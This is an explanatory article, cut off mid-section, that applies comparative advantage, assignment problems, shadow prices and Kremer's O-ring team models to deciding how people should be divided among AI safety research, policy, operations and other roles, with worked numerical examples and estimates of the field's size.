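# Comparative and absolute advantage in allocating people across AI safety work

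## What comparative advantage means, and how it carries over to a community with a shared goal

Comparative advantage is an idea from the economics of trade that explains why two countries, or two people, can gain by dividing work between them even when one is better at all of it. Since at least 2014, people in effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good) have applied the idea to choosing careers. It is relevant to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, because few people work in that field and their jobs range from writing research papers to drafting laws, running payrolls and handing out grants. A capable person could often do several of these jobs. Which one they should take depends partly on who else could do the others, and it may not be the one they do best.

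### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The classic example of comparative advantage comes from the English economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (first published in 1817). In his example, making one unit of cloth in England takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and making one unit of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine 80.

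| | Men for one unit of cloth | Men for one unit of wine | Wine forgone per unit of cloth | Cloth forgone per unit of wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 0.89 |

Portugal needs fewer men to produce either good. Economists call this an absolute advantage, which means being more productive than someone else at a given task. According to *An Evaluation of David Ricardo's Theory of Comparative Costs*, England would have had nothing to sell to Portugal under Adam Smith's older theory, which relied on absolute advantage alone.

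Ricardo's argument depends on opportunity cost, which is what people give up by spending their time on one task instead of the best alternative. The 100 Englishmen who make a unit of cloth could have made 100/120, or 0.83, of a unit of wine. The 90 Portuguese who make a unit of cloth could have made 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine. England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, so it has the lower opportunity cost, and therefore the comparative advantage, in cloth. The opportunity costs of wine are the reciprocals of these figures, so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. With two goods, each partner has a comparative advantage in exactly one, unless their opportunity costs are equal, in which case neither has a comparative advantage.

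If the two countries swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England uses the labour of 100 men to make the cloth and receives wine that would have taken 120, a saving of 20. Portugal uses 80 to make the wine and receives cloth that would have taken 90, a saving of 10. Any rate between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth leaves both better off. Portugal gains by importing cloth, even though it can make cloth with less labour than England, because its workers are better employed making wine.

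Ricardo's example depends on capital and labour not moving freely between countries, a condition that people who borrow the example tend to drop. If capital and labour did move freely, he wrote, it would be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. England goes on making cloth because Englishmen and their money mostly stay in England. He thought the argument did not apply within one country, where capital soon moves from London to Yorkshire if it earns more there.

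Comparative advantage applies to individuals as it does to countries, because one person's working hours can't be transferred to another. Suppose a senior researcher needs 80 hours to write a paper and 90 to organise a training workshop, while a junior colleague needs 120 and 100. If each writes one paper and organises one workshop, they spend 390 hours between them. If the senior writes both papers and the junior organises both workshops, they produce the same output in 360 hours. The senior should therefore leave the workshops to the junior, despite being faster at organising them.

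### Why it does not mean doing what you are best at

When people talk about careers, they often use "play to your comparative advantage" to mean "do the thing you're best at", which is frequently bad advice. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post by someone who talks to job candidates at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives an example. A candidate believes they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure in-house database. Since no charity needs this done, they conclude that their comparative advantage lies in staying put. But the candidate has only compared themselves with other people at one task, which is a test of absolute advantage, and hasn't asked what their time would be worth elsewhere. In economists' terms, they have considered the supply of labour but not the demand for it. The post argues that the world sometimes needs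 a fairly ordinary graphic designer at a good organisation more than a superb database optimiser at an indifferent one.

A commenter on the post quotes a cleaner illustration from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but in that time he could film an advertisement for $30,000. His neighbor Kaitlyn would take four hours to mow it, and in that time she could earn $50 at McDonald's. James has the absolute advantage in mowing, but Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage, since mowing costs her $50 and him $30,000. In the commenter's variation, James is the best lawn-mower in the world and no better than any other celebrity at making advertisements, but he should still make the advertisement.

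Ranking your own skills against one another also doesn't identify your comparative advantage. Two researchers may each be better at research than at anything else, yet one of them will nearly always have the lower opportunity cost in management. Comparative advantage also depends on whom you are compared with. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* gives the example of a talented programmer with some gift for managing people. She has a comparative advantage in programming relative to most of the world, but in management relative to the other programmers at her firm.

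The database post argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. The theory works well when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, but that is rare, and applicants usually don't know who else has applied. This is a fair criticism of how people use the idea, since applicants can't compare their opportunity costs with those of candidates they know nothing about, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

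### When everyone wants the same thing

In Ricardo's example, each country trades for its own benefit, so Portugal ships wine only because it gets cloth in return. The junior researcher who organises two workshops gets no paper in return and does not need one. If both colleagues want the papers and the workshops to exist, both gain from the 30 hours they save, no matter which of them saves the time. Three things change when the people trading are altruists with a shared goal.

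In a community with a shared goal, people can swap roles without paying each other, so they don't have to agree on a rate. They judge an arrangement by the group's total impact, and a person may be right to take a role in which their own visible contribution shrinks, so long as someone else's grows by more. However, the community loses the guidance that prices give in trade. In Ricardo's account, a merchant who sees cloth at £45 in England and £50 in Portugal ships it for the profit, without knowing anything about vineyards, and people end up in the right trades without anyone having planned it. People trying to do good have no such prices, as the career advice charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, so they must coordinate by other means.

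For example, in the charity's early days Benjamin Todd, the article's main author, and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. They compared the two arrangements. Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, so Todd ran the charity and Matt earned to give, although Todd might have done more good by earning if he had considered only his own options. Neither paid the other to settle it. Todd says they also wanted jobs that they would enjoy and that would help their later careers. Members of real communities share a goal only in part, and they have personal needs to meet as well.

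"Comparative advantage" has a second meaning in this literature. 80,000 Hours uses it for the job in which a person does the most good, taking coordination with others into account. Ricardo's sense depends only on how two parties compare at two tasks, while the newer sense depends on the whole group, how much each kind of work is worth, and how many openings there are. A person can therefore have a comparative advantage in one sense but not the other. For example, if a field has room for any number of policy advocates, and two friends would each do far more good in advocacy than in research, both should be advocates, even though one of them must have the comparative advantage in research in Ricardo's sense. "Best coordinated role" is a clearer name for the newer idea.

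A person can look for that role in two ways. Single-player reasoning means choosing the best action while assuming that everyone else's choices stay fixed, so the person goes where one more worker would add most today. The portfolio approach means working out the best allocation for the whole group, then choosing the role that moves the group towards it. For example, a person may leave research for operations because the group has researchers to spare and nobody to run its offices.

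The label "single-player thinking" comes from the title of 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, which warns against it. Todd had already argued in 2016, in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, that the simpler method worked well enough in the early days of effective altruism but began to break down once the community had thousands of members who would change their plans in response to one another. 80,000 Hours concedes that the portfolio approach is impossible to carry out in full. Nobody knows the ideal allocation, and some people would not change roles to match it. A group may also be so far from the ideal that the most useful thing for one member to do now is something the ideal plan would not assign to them. In practice, the portfolio approach means comparing a few people and a few roles, and improving the allocation a little at a time.

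### The kinds of work, and how many people do it

AI safety work falls roughly into seven kinds.

- Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. Some study a model's internal workings, which they call interpretability, and others test models for dangerous abilities.
- Engineers build the software and computing set-ups on which those experiments run. In a small team the same person may do both jobs.
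- Information security specialists protect AI developers' systems, and above all the trained models themselves, from theft and tampering.
- Policy and governance staff draft and analyse laws, technical standards and company rules, and try to persuade officials to adopt them.
- Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment, finance and events, so that an organisation can function and grow.
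- Field-builders recruit, train, place and connect people. They run fellowships such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, as well as courses, student groups and shared offices.
- Grantmakers judge proposals and decide which projects get philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field.

The categories of work overlap. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts both grantmaking and managing researchers as field-building, and employers often use "generalist" for anyone who runs operations, programmes, organisations or research teams without doing research.

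Benjamin Hilton (2023) estimated for 80,000 Hours, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, that there were about 400 such people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them worked in technical research. The charity's newer figures show growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

That last number is probably a lower bound. On the same page, 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If both figures used the same definition, the former students of a seven-person organisation would make up almost the entire field, which is hard to believe. More likely, the alumni count includes jobs that the field count leaves out. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the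 world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI. Answering a reader's question online, Todd was "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organisations, that the number working on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished.

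Safety staff are hardest to count at the AI companies themselves. When the companies declined to give figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. She published the result in March 2026 in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The firm found 373 people in safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count included temporary fellows, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and people who work on protecting users' mental health, so it does not measure quite the same thing as Hilton's estimate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the total too low, but none offered another. Anthropic said that safety work ran through all its main teams. That may well be true, and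 if so, a headcount from job titles is nearly meaningless.

The best available estimate for late 2026 is that a few thousand people work on AI safety, though this rests more on informed guesses than on a census. 80,000 Hours suspects, but is not sure, that comparative advantage matters more in small groups than in large populations, where one extra worker hardly lowers the value of the next. Once a few thousand people are divided among seven kinds of work, and then by speciality, seniority and city, many jobs have only a handful of plausible candidates. Each of those candidates may have good reason to ask what the others would do instead.

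## How the best allocation of people to roles is worked out

To divide its members among roles, a group needs to know how much impact each member would have in each role. It also needs to know how their work combines, which depends on how many openings there are and whether one kind of work is useful without another. If the way their work combines changes, the best allocation can change even though everyone's abilities stay the same.

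### Two people, two roles

Benjamin Todd's 2018 article for 80,000 Hours gives a simple example in which Carlie and Dave are each choosing between research and outreach. The table shows the impact each would have in each role, in arbitrary units.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both roles have room for both people, both should do outreach, because each has more impact there. Their total impact is then 7 + 4 = 11. Dave can work out his best role without knowing anything about Carlie.

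Now suppose that each role has only one opening, so a second person there would add nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, their total impact is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than he is at research, because moving from outreach to research reduces his impact by 3 units and would reduce hers by 5.

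A role with a single opening is an extreme case of diminishing returns, because a second worker would add nothing. Diminishing returns means that each additional worker adds less than the one before, and it is common because people usually take the best opportunities first. A research group that can afford three hires might choose an economist, a biologist and a psychologist, and anyone it hired after that would have less valuable work to do. In most fields the value of the next worker falls gradually, so the one-opening case is a simplification.

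### What happens when the work adds up differently

In economics, a production function is a formula for calculating the value that people's work produces. In an appendix, Todd applies several such functions to Carlie and Dave, but he lowers Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3 without comment, which reverses two of his results. The table below keeps the original 4. R is the pair's total research, O is their total outreach, and the best result in each row is in bold.

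| Value produced | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach | Both research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R + O, unlimited openings | 8 | 6 | **11** | 3 |
| R + O, one opening per role | **8** | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| √R + √O | **3.65** | 3.41 | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| R × O | 7 | **8** | 0 | 0 |
| R² + O² | 50 | 20 | **121** | 9 |

The square roots in the third row are a gentler form of diminishing returns, since doubling the research multiplies its value by only 1.4. Once Carlie is doing outreach, Dave would raise the value of outreach from √7 to √11 by joining her, a gain of 0.67. If he did research instead, he would raise its value from 0 to 1, since no one else is doing it. He should do research, as he should when each role has one opening.

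The squares in the last row stand for increasing returns, where each additional worker adds more than the one before. Concentrating people in one role then produces more, so both should do outreach. It may even be better for someone to leave their best role to join a strong colleague. A person who could produce 5 units of research or 4 of outreach would do better to join Carlie in outreach, because (7 + 4)² is 121, while 7² + 5² is 74.

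If the group's total is research multiplied by outreach (R × O), the best allocation is the reverse of the one-opening case. This formula represents complementarity, in which more or better work of one kind raises the value of work of another kind. If nobody does outreach, nobody hears about the research, so the total is zero however good the research is. Carlie should now do research and Dave outreach, for a total of 8, compared with 7 if they swap roles. With the appendix's figure of 3 for Dave's outreach, the totals are 6 and 7, so Carlie should stay in outreach. Todd also tries the square root of R multiplied by the square root of O, which combines complementarity with diminishing returns. This ranks the allocations in the same order as R × O, because taking the square root of two numbers never changes which is larger.

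### Differences and ratios

The reversal comes from comparing the group's total impact under each assignment. With one opening per role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research if 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4, which is the same as 7 − 2 being more than 4 − 1. These differences are the impact each person would lose by moving from outreach to research. Carlie would lose 5 and Dave 3, so Dave should do research.

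When research and outreach are multiplied, Carlie should do outreach if 7 × 1 is more than 2 × 4, that is, if 7/2 is more than 4/1. This comparison of ratios is Ricardo's test. Carlie forgoes 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, and Dave forgoes 4. Her opportunity cost is lower, so she has the comparative advantage in research. Moving Carlie to research and Dave to outreach doubles the research, from 1 to 2, and cuts the outreach by only 43%, from 7 to 4.

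With the original figures and one opening per role, 80,000 Hours recommends the opposite allocation to the one Ricardo's test would give. The article uses the newer sense of "comparative advantage", so it isn't wrong, but the example will confuse a reader who checks it against an economics textbook.

In 1957 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann published a paper on the same problem, known as the assignment problem, of how to match workers to firms, one to each, so that total output is as high as possible. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, teaches the paper with an example very like Todd's. Worker 1 would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second. Worker 2 would produce 2 at the first and 11 at the second. By the ratio test, Worker 1 belongs at the second firm, since 9/1 is more than 11/2, but that arrangement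 yields 9 + 2 = 11 and the other yields 1 + 11 = 12. If the second firm could employ both, they would produce 20 there. Heckman concludes that neither absolute nor comparative advantage determines the best assignment. It depends on opportunity cost, measured in the output that the group would forgo.

In *A Rehabilitation of Absolute Advantage*, MacDonald and Markusen (1985) conclude more generally that efficient allocations always depend on both people's absolute levels of ability and the production function. A summary measure such as comparative advantage is enough to determine them only in very special circumstances.

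The two tests also need different information. A ratio test works even if the two goods have no common unit, so Ricardo could compare England with Portugal without deciding how many barrels of wine a bolt of cloth is worth. Comparing differences makes sense only if research and outreach are measured in the same units of impact. Suppose outreach is worth a quarter of what the first table assumes, so that Carlie's figure is 1.75 and Dave's is 1. The ratio test gives the same result, since dividing a whole column by four doesn't change which person has the higher ratio. But with one opening per role, Carlie should now do research and Dave outreach, for a total impact of 2 + 1 = 3 rather than 1.75 + 1 = 2.75 the other way round. People who disagree about how much outreach is worth compared with research may therefore disagree about who should do which, even if they agree about everyone's skills.

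In another example from 80,000 Hours, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie could produce 3 units of value in direct work or donate $4 by earning to give, and each Dave could produce 1 unit or donate $2. Every direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn to give, although each can donate only half as much as a Carlie. A Carlie in direct work forgoes $1.33 in donations for each unit she produces, while a Dave would forgo $2. The ratio test gives the right answer here because funding and direct work are complementary and neither is limited to a fixed number of openings.

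### Small teams and large fields

The square-root formula supports 80,000 Hours' suspicion that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, and the effect appears even when others are doing surprisingly little work. In the original example, Carlie and Dave are the only people doing either kind of work, and research is the better choice for Dave only because nobody else is doing any. Suppose instead that others are already producing one unit of research and one of outreach. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is √8 + √2 = 4.24, but if both do outreach, it is √12 + √1 = 4.46, so outreach is now the better choice for Dave.

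Suppose a large field is badly out of balance, already producing 1,400 units of outreach and only 100 of research. Under the square-root formula, one more unit of research is worth about 3.7 times as much as one more unit of outreach. Carlie's 2 units of research are worth about 7.5 units of outreach, more than the 7 she could produce, so she should do research. Dave's 1 unit of research is worth about 3.7 units of outreach, less than the 4 he could produce, so he should do outreach. Ricardo's test gives the same allocation.

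Rosen (1977), in *Labor Quality, the Demand for Skills, and Market Selection*, works out the general case for workers whose output in each activity is proportional to the time they spend on it. Each activity has a piece rate, a payment per unit of output. With two activities, Rosen ranks workers by the ratio of what they could produce in one to what they could produce in the other. The ratio between the piece rates divides this ranking, so that workers on one side earn more in the first activity and those on the other side earn more in the second. If the rates are right, the allocation is efficient when workers pick the activity that pays them best. Demand for the two kinds of output determines where the division falls. As research becomes more valuable relative to outreach, Carlie switches to research when a unit of it is worth more than 3.5 units of outreach, and Dave when it is worth more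 than 4.

In AI safety, an organisation filling a single role, such as head of operations, should compare differences in impact. When hundreds of people could each add a little to a large body of research or policy work, comparing ratios is more accurate, once someone has judged how much a little more of each kind of work is worth.

### Three people, three roles

Two people can fill two openings in two ways, while three people can fill three openings in six. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cho could each work in research, policy or operations, that each role has one opening, and that the figures are in the same units of impact.

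| | Research | Policy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Cho | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Ana is the best of the three at everything, and all three do their best work in research. The best of the six possible allocations still puts Ana in a role other than research. Filling the roles one at a time, starting with the most valuable, would miss this allocation because it would put her in research.

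| Research | Policy | Operations | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Cho | 8 + 9 + 4 = 21 |
| Ana | Ben | Cho | 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 |
| Ben | Cho | Ana | 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 |
| Ana | Cho | Ben | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 |
| Cho | Ana | Ben | 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 |
| Cho | Ben | Ana | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 |

Ana belongs in policy because she is only 2 units better than Ben at research but 5 units better than Cho, the next best, at policy. Ben would be nearly useless in policy or operations, so moving him out of research would greatly reduce the group's output. Cho is the weakest researcher and loses only 1 unit by going into operations. If Ana takes the research job because she is the best researcher, the group can reach 17 units at most, 4 fewer than with this allocation.

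The best allocation often leaves out the largest figure in the table, as it does here with Ana's 10. *The Assignment Game I*, by Shapley and Shubik, gives a table of three sellers and three buyers in which the most valuable match is worth 9. The best set of matches is worth 16 and leaves out that match, and any set that includes it is worth at most 14.

Checking every allocation soon becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Ten people and ten roles allow about 3.6 million allocations, and twenty of each allow more than two quintillion. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published an efficient method for finding the best one in 1955, and a computer can now solve quite large cases quickly. But a community can't fill in the table the method needs, because nobody knows what each person would achieve in each role.

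Comparing people only two at a time can also miss gains that need three or more people to change roles at once. Suppose that three people each produce 2 units in their present roles, for a total of 6. The first would produce 3 in the second's role, the second 3 in the third's, and the third 3 in the first's. Each would produce nothing in the remaining role. If any two of them swap, one produces 1 unit more and the other 2 units less, so no swap raises the total. If all three move to the roles where they would produce 3, the total rises to 9. Pairwise comparison is still the most practical way to improve an allocation.

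### Shadow prices

Ana, Ben and Cho can find the right roles without seeing one another's figures. Each person subtracts 3 from their impact in research, 1 in policy and nothing in operations, then picks the role with the highest result.

| | Research (10, 8 or 5, less 3) | Policy (9, 3 or 4, less 1) | Operations (5, 2 or 4, less 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | **8** | 5 |
| Ben | **5** | 2 | 2 |
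| Cho | 2 | 3 | **4** |

Ana chooses policy, Ben research and Cho operations, which is the best allocation. Ana doesn't need to know that Ben exists, because the charge of 3 for research already reflects that someone else can make good use of the opening.

Economists call such charges shadow prices, because nobody pays them. In a lecture, Koopmans described how an optimal solution to this kind of problem comes with a shadow price for each resource. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had called them "resolving multipliers" in 1939. Shapley and Shubik proved that suitable prices exist for every assignment problem like this one. In their version the roles are houses, and each buyer finds the right one by "direct comparative shopping", looking only at the prices and at what each house is worth to them. Heckman makes the same point about employers, who need to know only the wages and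 what each worker would produce for them, not the output at other firms.

The shadow price of a role is the extra impact that the group would gain from one more opening in it. When people and jobs come in whole numbers, this is only the lowest of several prices that would work. A second research opening would raise the group's total by 1, from 21 to 22, because Ana could move there and leave policy to Cho, with operations empty. Losing the only research opening would lower the total by 8, to 13, because the best remaining arrangement has Ana in policy and Cho in operations. The charge of 3 lies between 1 and 8.

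The lowest prices, 1 for research and 0 for the other roles, are also consistent with the best allocation, but they leave some people undecided. Ana would have 9 left over in either research or policy, and Cho would have 4 left over in any role, so somebody would have to break the ties correctly. Shapley and Shubik found that prices in such problems are seldom unique. *A many-to-one job market* (2024) reports the same for markets in which one employer hires several workers, which typically have infinitely many workable sets of salaries. A planner who wanted to publish shadow prices for AI safety jobs could therefore use rough ones, as long as they were right relative to one another.

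When there are more people than openings, prices change a great deal and some people are left out. Suppose a fourth person, Dee, would produce 7 in research, 6 in policy and 3 in operations, and could do nothing useful elsewhere. She is better than Ben at two of the three roles, and better than Cho at two. The best allocation stays the same and leaves her out, because the best one that includes her totals only 20. So a person who fails to get a job may be a better all-rounder than people who did. Heckman shows that the least productive workers are left out if one scale ranks all workers, another ranks all firms, and better workers gain more from better firms. Dee's case doesn't fit those assumptions, because no single scale ranks her against Ben and Cho.

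With Dee waiting for a role, one more research opening would add 7 units, up from 1 before. One more policy opening would add 6, and one more operations opening would add 3. Another candidate like Dee would add nothing. In a field where candidates are waiting for openings, someone who can create a good job adds more than someone who can only fill one.

### Does the theory mislead people?

Ben West argues in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* that the theory misleads people because they ignore the demand for labour, as the candidate with the database job did. If everyone did only what they were best in the world at, he says, the world would have one chef and one baker. Some readers objected to the joke because there are far more people than kinds of job, so most people aren't the best in the world at anything and the rule would give them no advice. Their objection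 is correct but does little to help the database expert.

Demand enters the theory through shadow prices. Suppose the candidate's database work is worth 1 unit, and they could do graphic design worth 4 at a charity with one vacancy. If nobody else wants the vacancy, its shadow price is zero and the candidate should take it. But if another designer, who would otherwise do nothing useful, could do work worth 5 there, the vacancy's price is somewhere between 3 and 5. At a price of 4, the candidate's design work is worth nothing after subtracting the price, so they should stay with the database. The candidate's skills are the same in both cases, but the charity needs them less in the second. Ignoring demand amounts to setting every price to zero or leaving out the other columns of the table.

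West also points out that two people are seldom the only candidates for the same two jobs. The arithmetic works for any number of people, as the example of Ana, Ben and Cho shows, but applicants don't have the figures they would need. 80,000 Hours admits that real cases are usually messier than its example. Even with only two jobs, three people may be involved. If the first takes one job, the second takes the other, but if the first changes their mind, a third steps in. Nobody publishes shadow prices either, so applicants can't look up the answer.

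West advises people to apply anyway and let the hiring manager decide, because the manager can see the other candidates. This is far better than ruling yourself out on a guess, but it solves only part of the problem. A research manager who interviewed Ana and Ben would hire Ana, who scores 10 to Ben's 8, and the group's total would fall from 21 to 17 at best. To avoid this, the manager would need to know what Ana could do in policy and care about it. 80,000 Hours says that managers in effective altruism already consider this to some degree, since they don't want to hire someone who could have far more impact elsewhere.

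Applicants can also learn something from the results. A software engineer who replied to West's post thought they were better at engineering than writing, but had little luck with engineering applications in effective altruism and kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. The engineer wondered whether the community already had plenty of strong engineers and fewer good writers. Rejections and prizes are a noisy substitute for prices, since a few of either could easily be chance, but they give some information about demand.

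### When none of this matters

If a shadow price of zero on every role would still lead to the best allocation, people can ignore all of this and each take the role in which they would do the most good. Carlie and Dave do this when outreach has room for both.

80,000 Hours imagines a community that needs half its members in research and half in operations. If half are best suited to each, everyone can do what suits them. If 70% are best suited to research, some of the surplus 20% may have to move to operations. The people who should move are those whose impact would fall least, and they aren't necessarily the worst researchers. Someone who would produce 6 in research and 5 in operations should move before someone who would produce 4 and 1, because the move loses 1 instead of 3.

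It also matters little who does what when people are much alike. If Carlie and Dave both scored 2 for research and 7 for outreach, and each role had one opening, one of them should still do research, because filling both roles gives a total of 9 and filling only outreach gives 7. But it wouldn't matter which of them did it. The same holds on a larger scale in Rosen's model, where the more alike workers are in their relative abilities, the less a group gains by sorting them carefully.

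## How teamwork changes where strong people should go

The tables in the previous section gave each person a fixed figure for each role, but in a team, a person's impact also depends on how well their colleagues do their parts. An excellent researcher may do the most good working beside another excellent researcher or leading less experienced people, depending on how the team members' work combines.

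### Kremer's O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work that consists of several tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the whole. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because the temperature at launch made one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer measures a worker's quality by the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. A worker of quality 0.95 might have a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or might always take 5% off its value. The team's output is all these qualities multiplied together. In this model, adding workers can't make up for lower quality, so two mediocre chefs do not replace a good one.

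Suppose four people of quality 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 form two teams of two, and each team's output is the product of its members' quality. If the two strong people work together, their team produces 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 1.06. If each strong person takes a weak partner, each team produces 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, for a total of 0.90. Pairing people of equal quality produces more for any two different levels of quality, because the totals differ by the square of the gap in quality, here 0.4² = 0.16.

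Grouping strong people together produces more in total because a good colleague adds more to a team that is already good. Replacing a partner of quality 0.5 with one of quality 0.9 adds 0.36 to the output of a strong worker's team and 0.20 to that of a weak worker's team. Firms in Kremer's model compete for staff, so those with the best people bid the most for the next good recruit. He suggests this helps explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

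By the same arithmetic, a strong research team loses a lot of output when its manager or operations lead is weak. Four researchers of quality 0.9 with an operations lead of 0.5 produce 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.33. With a lead of 0.9 they produce 0.59. If the researchers are all of quality 0.5, the same improvement in the lead raises output only from 0.03 to 0.06. The better lead adds about ten times as much to the strong team as to the weak one.

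In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cho, Cho went into operations because she gave up least by leaving research. That was right because the example assumed that the outputs of the three roles add up. But if operations multiplies the value of the research, filling the role with whoever is least missed elsewhere can be a serious mistake.

Few errors in operations are as destructive as a failed O-ring, though. A late payroll annoys people but doesn't halve the value of their research. More realistically, a poor operations lead might preserve 90% of a team's value and a good one 98%. The better lead would then add about 0.05 to the strong team's output, much less than before but still ten times what they would add to the weak team's.

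Small differences in quality also compound when there are many tasks. A team of ten people of quality 0.95 produces 0.60, while a team of ten people of quality 0.90 produces 0.35.

Kremer has a variant of his model for work done in stages, where people can spot a mistake and throw out the item before anyone spends more time on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands if the result was acceptable. Suppose that a worker of quality 0.5 starts ten items and one of quality 0.9 finishes the five that survive. They produce 4.5 good items on average. If they swap places, they produce the same number, but the stronger worker spends time on ten items instead of five. So the strongest people should work on the last stages, where a mistake wastes the most effort.

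All of this assumes that employers can see who is good. Kremer shows that when they see only a noisy test score, they match people imperfectly, and some of the benefit of one person's training goes to their colleagues. People therefore train too little, which is why he argues for subsidising education. The same reasoning supports funding training in AI safety, where employers often have little to judge newcomers by.

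### When the lead's quality matters more

The O-ring model treats every task as equally sensitive to skill. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, drop that assumption. In their model, a manager and an assistant together produce output equal to the assistant's skill multiplied by the square of the manager's. The stronger of the two should always manage. If their skills are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, output is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 when the stronger person manages and 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225 when the roles are swapped.

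With people of quality 0.9 and 0.5, clustering still produces more. The strong pair produces 0.9³ = 0.729 and the weak pair 0.5³ = 0.125, for a total of 0.854. Two mixed teams, each with a strong lead, produce 2 × 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.81. But if the weaker people have quality 0.7, it is better to spread the strong people out as leads, because the mixed teams produce 2 × 0.7 × 0.9² = 1.134 and the clustered teams 0.729 + 0.343 = 1.072.

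Mixed teams produce more than teams of equals when the weaker worker has more than about 62% of the stronger one's quality. Mixing is better if L³ + H³ is less than 2LH², where L is the lower quality and H the higher. Dividing by H³ and writing x for L/H gives x³ + 1 < 2x, which holds for x between 0.618 and 1. Below 0.618, the benefit of matching people of equal quality outweighs the gain from having a strong lead on each team.

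The exact threshold means little, because Kremer and Maskin squared the lead's quality only to keep the algebra easy. With a power of 1.5 the threshold would be about 72%, and with a power of 3, about 54%. No power brings it below 50%, since two mixed teams would then produce less than the strong pair alone. So a strong person who leaves a strong team to lead others needs colleagues at least half as good, however much the lead matters.

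People in the middle may belong in either role. With four people of quality 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is highest, at 0.812, when the strongest leads one of the 0.7s and the other 0.7 leads the weakest. If the strongest leads the weakest and the two 0.7s work together, the total is 0.748. The two equally good people should hold different ranks here. Kremer and Maskin give the example of a business graduate who could take either a junior post at an investment bank or a senior one at a less prestigious firm. Someone choosing between a junior post on a leading safety team and running a small new one faces much the same choice. Spreading strong people across teams as leads requires having enough of them, and AI safety employers report a shortage of senior supervisors.

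Sometimes a second person serves as a backup for the first. Kremer mentions two pilots flying one aeroplane, where the flight fails only if both pilots do. Pilots of quality 0.9 and 0.5 then succeed with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and pairing the strongest with the weakest is best. The table compares four ways a pair's work might combine.

| How the pair's work combines | Weaker people 0.5: clustered | Weaker people 0.5: mixed | Weaker people 0.7: clustered | Weaker people 0.7: mixed |
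|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities add | 2.80 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Qualities multiply | **1.06** | 0.90 | **1.30** | 1.26 |
| Lead squared times assistant | **0.854** | 0.81 | 1.072 | **1.134** |
| One success is enough | 1.74 | **1.90** | 1.90 | **1.94** |

If people's contributions simply add up, it makes no difference who works with whom.

### What happens when scientists lose their colleagues

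It is hard to measure how much researchers raise one another's output, because good scientists choose to work with good scientists. Comparing strong departments with weak ones can't separate the effect of good colleagues from the scientists' own ability. Economists have got round this by studying scientists who lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own work.

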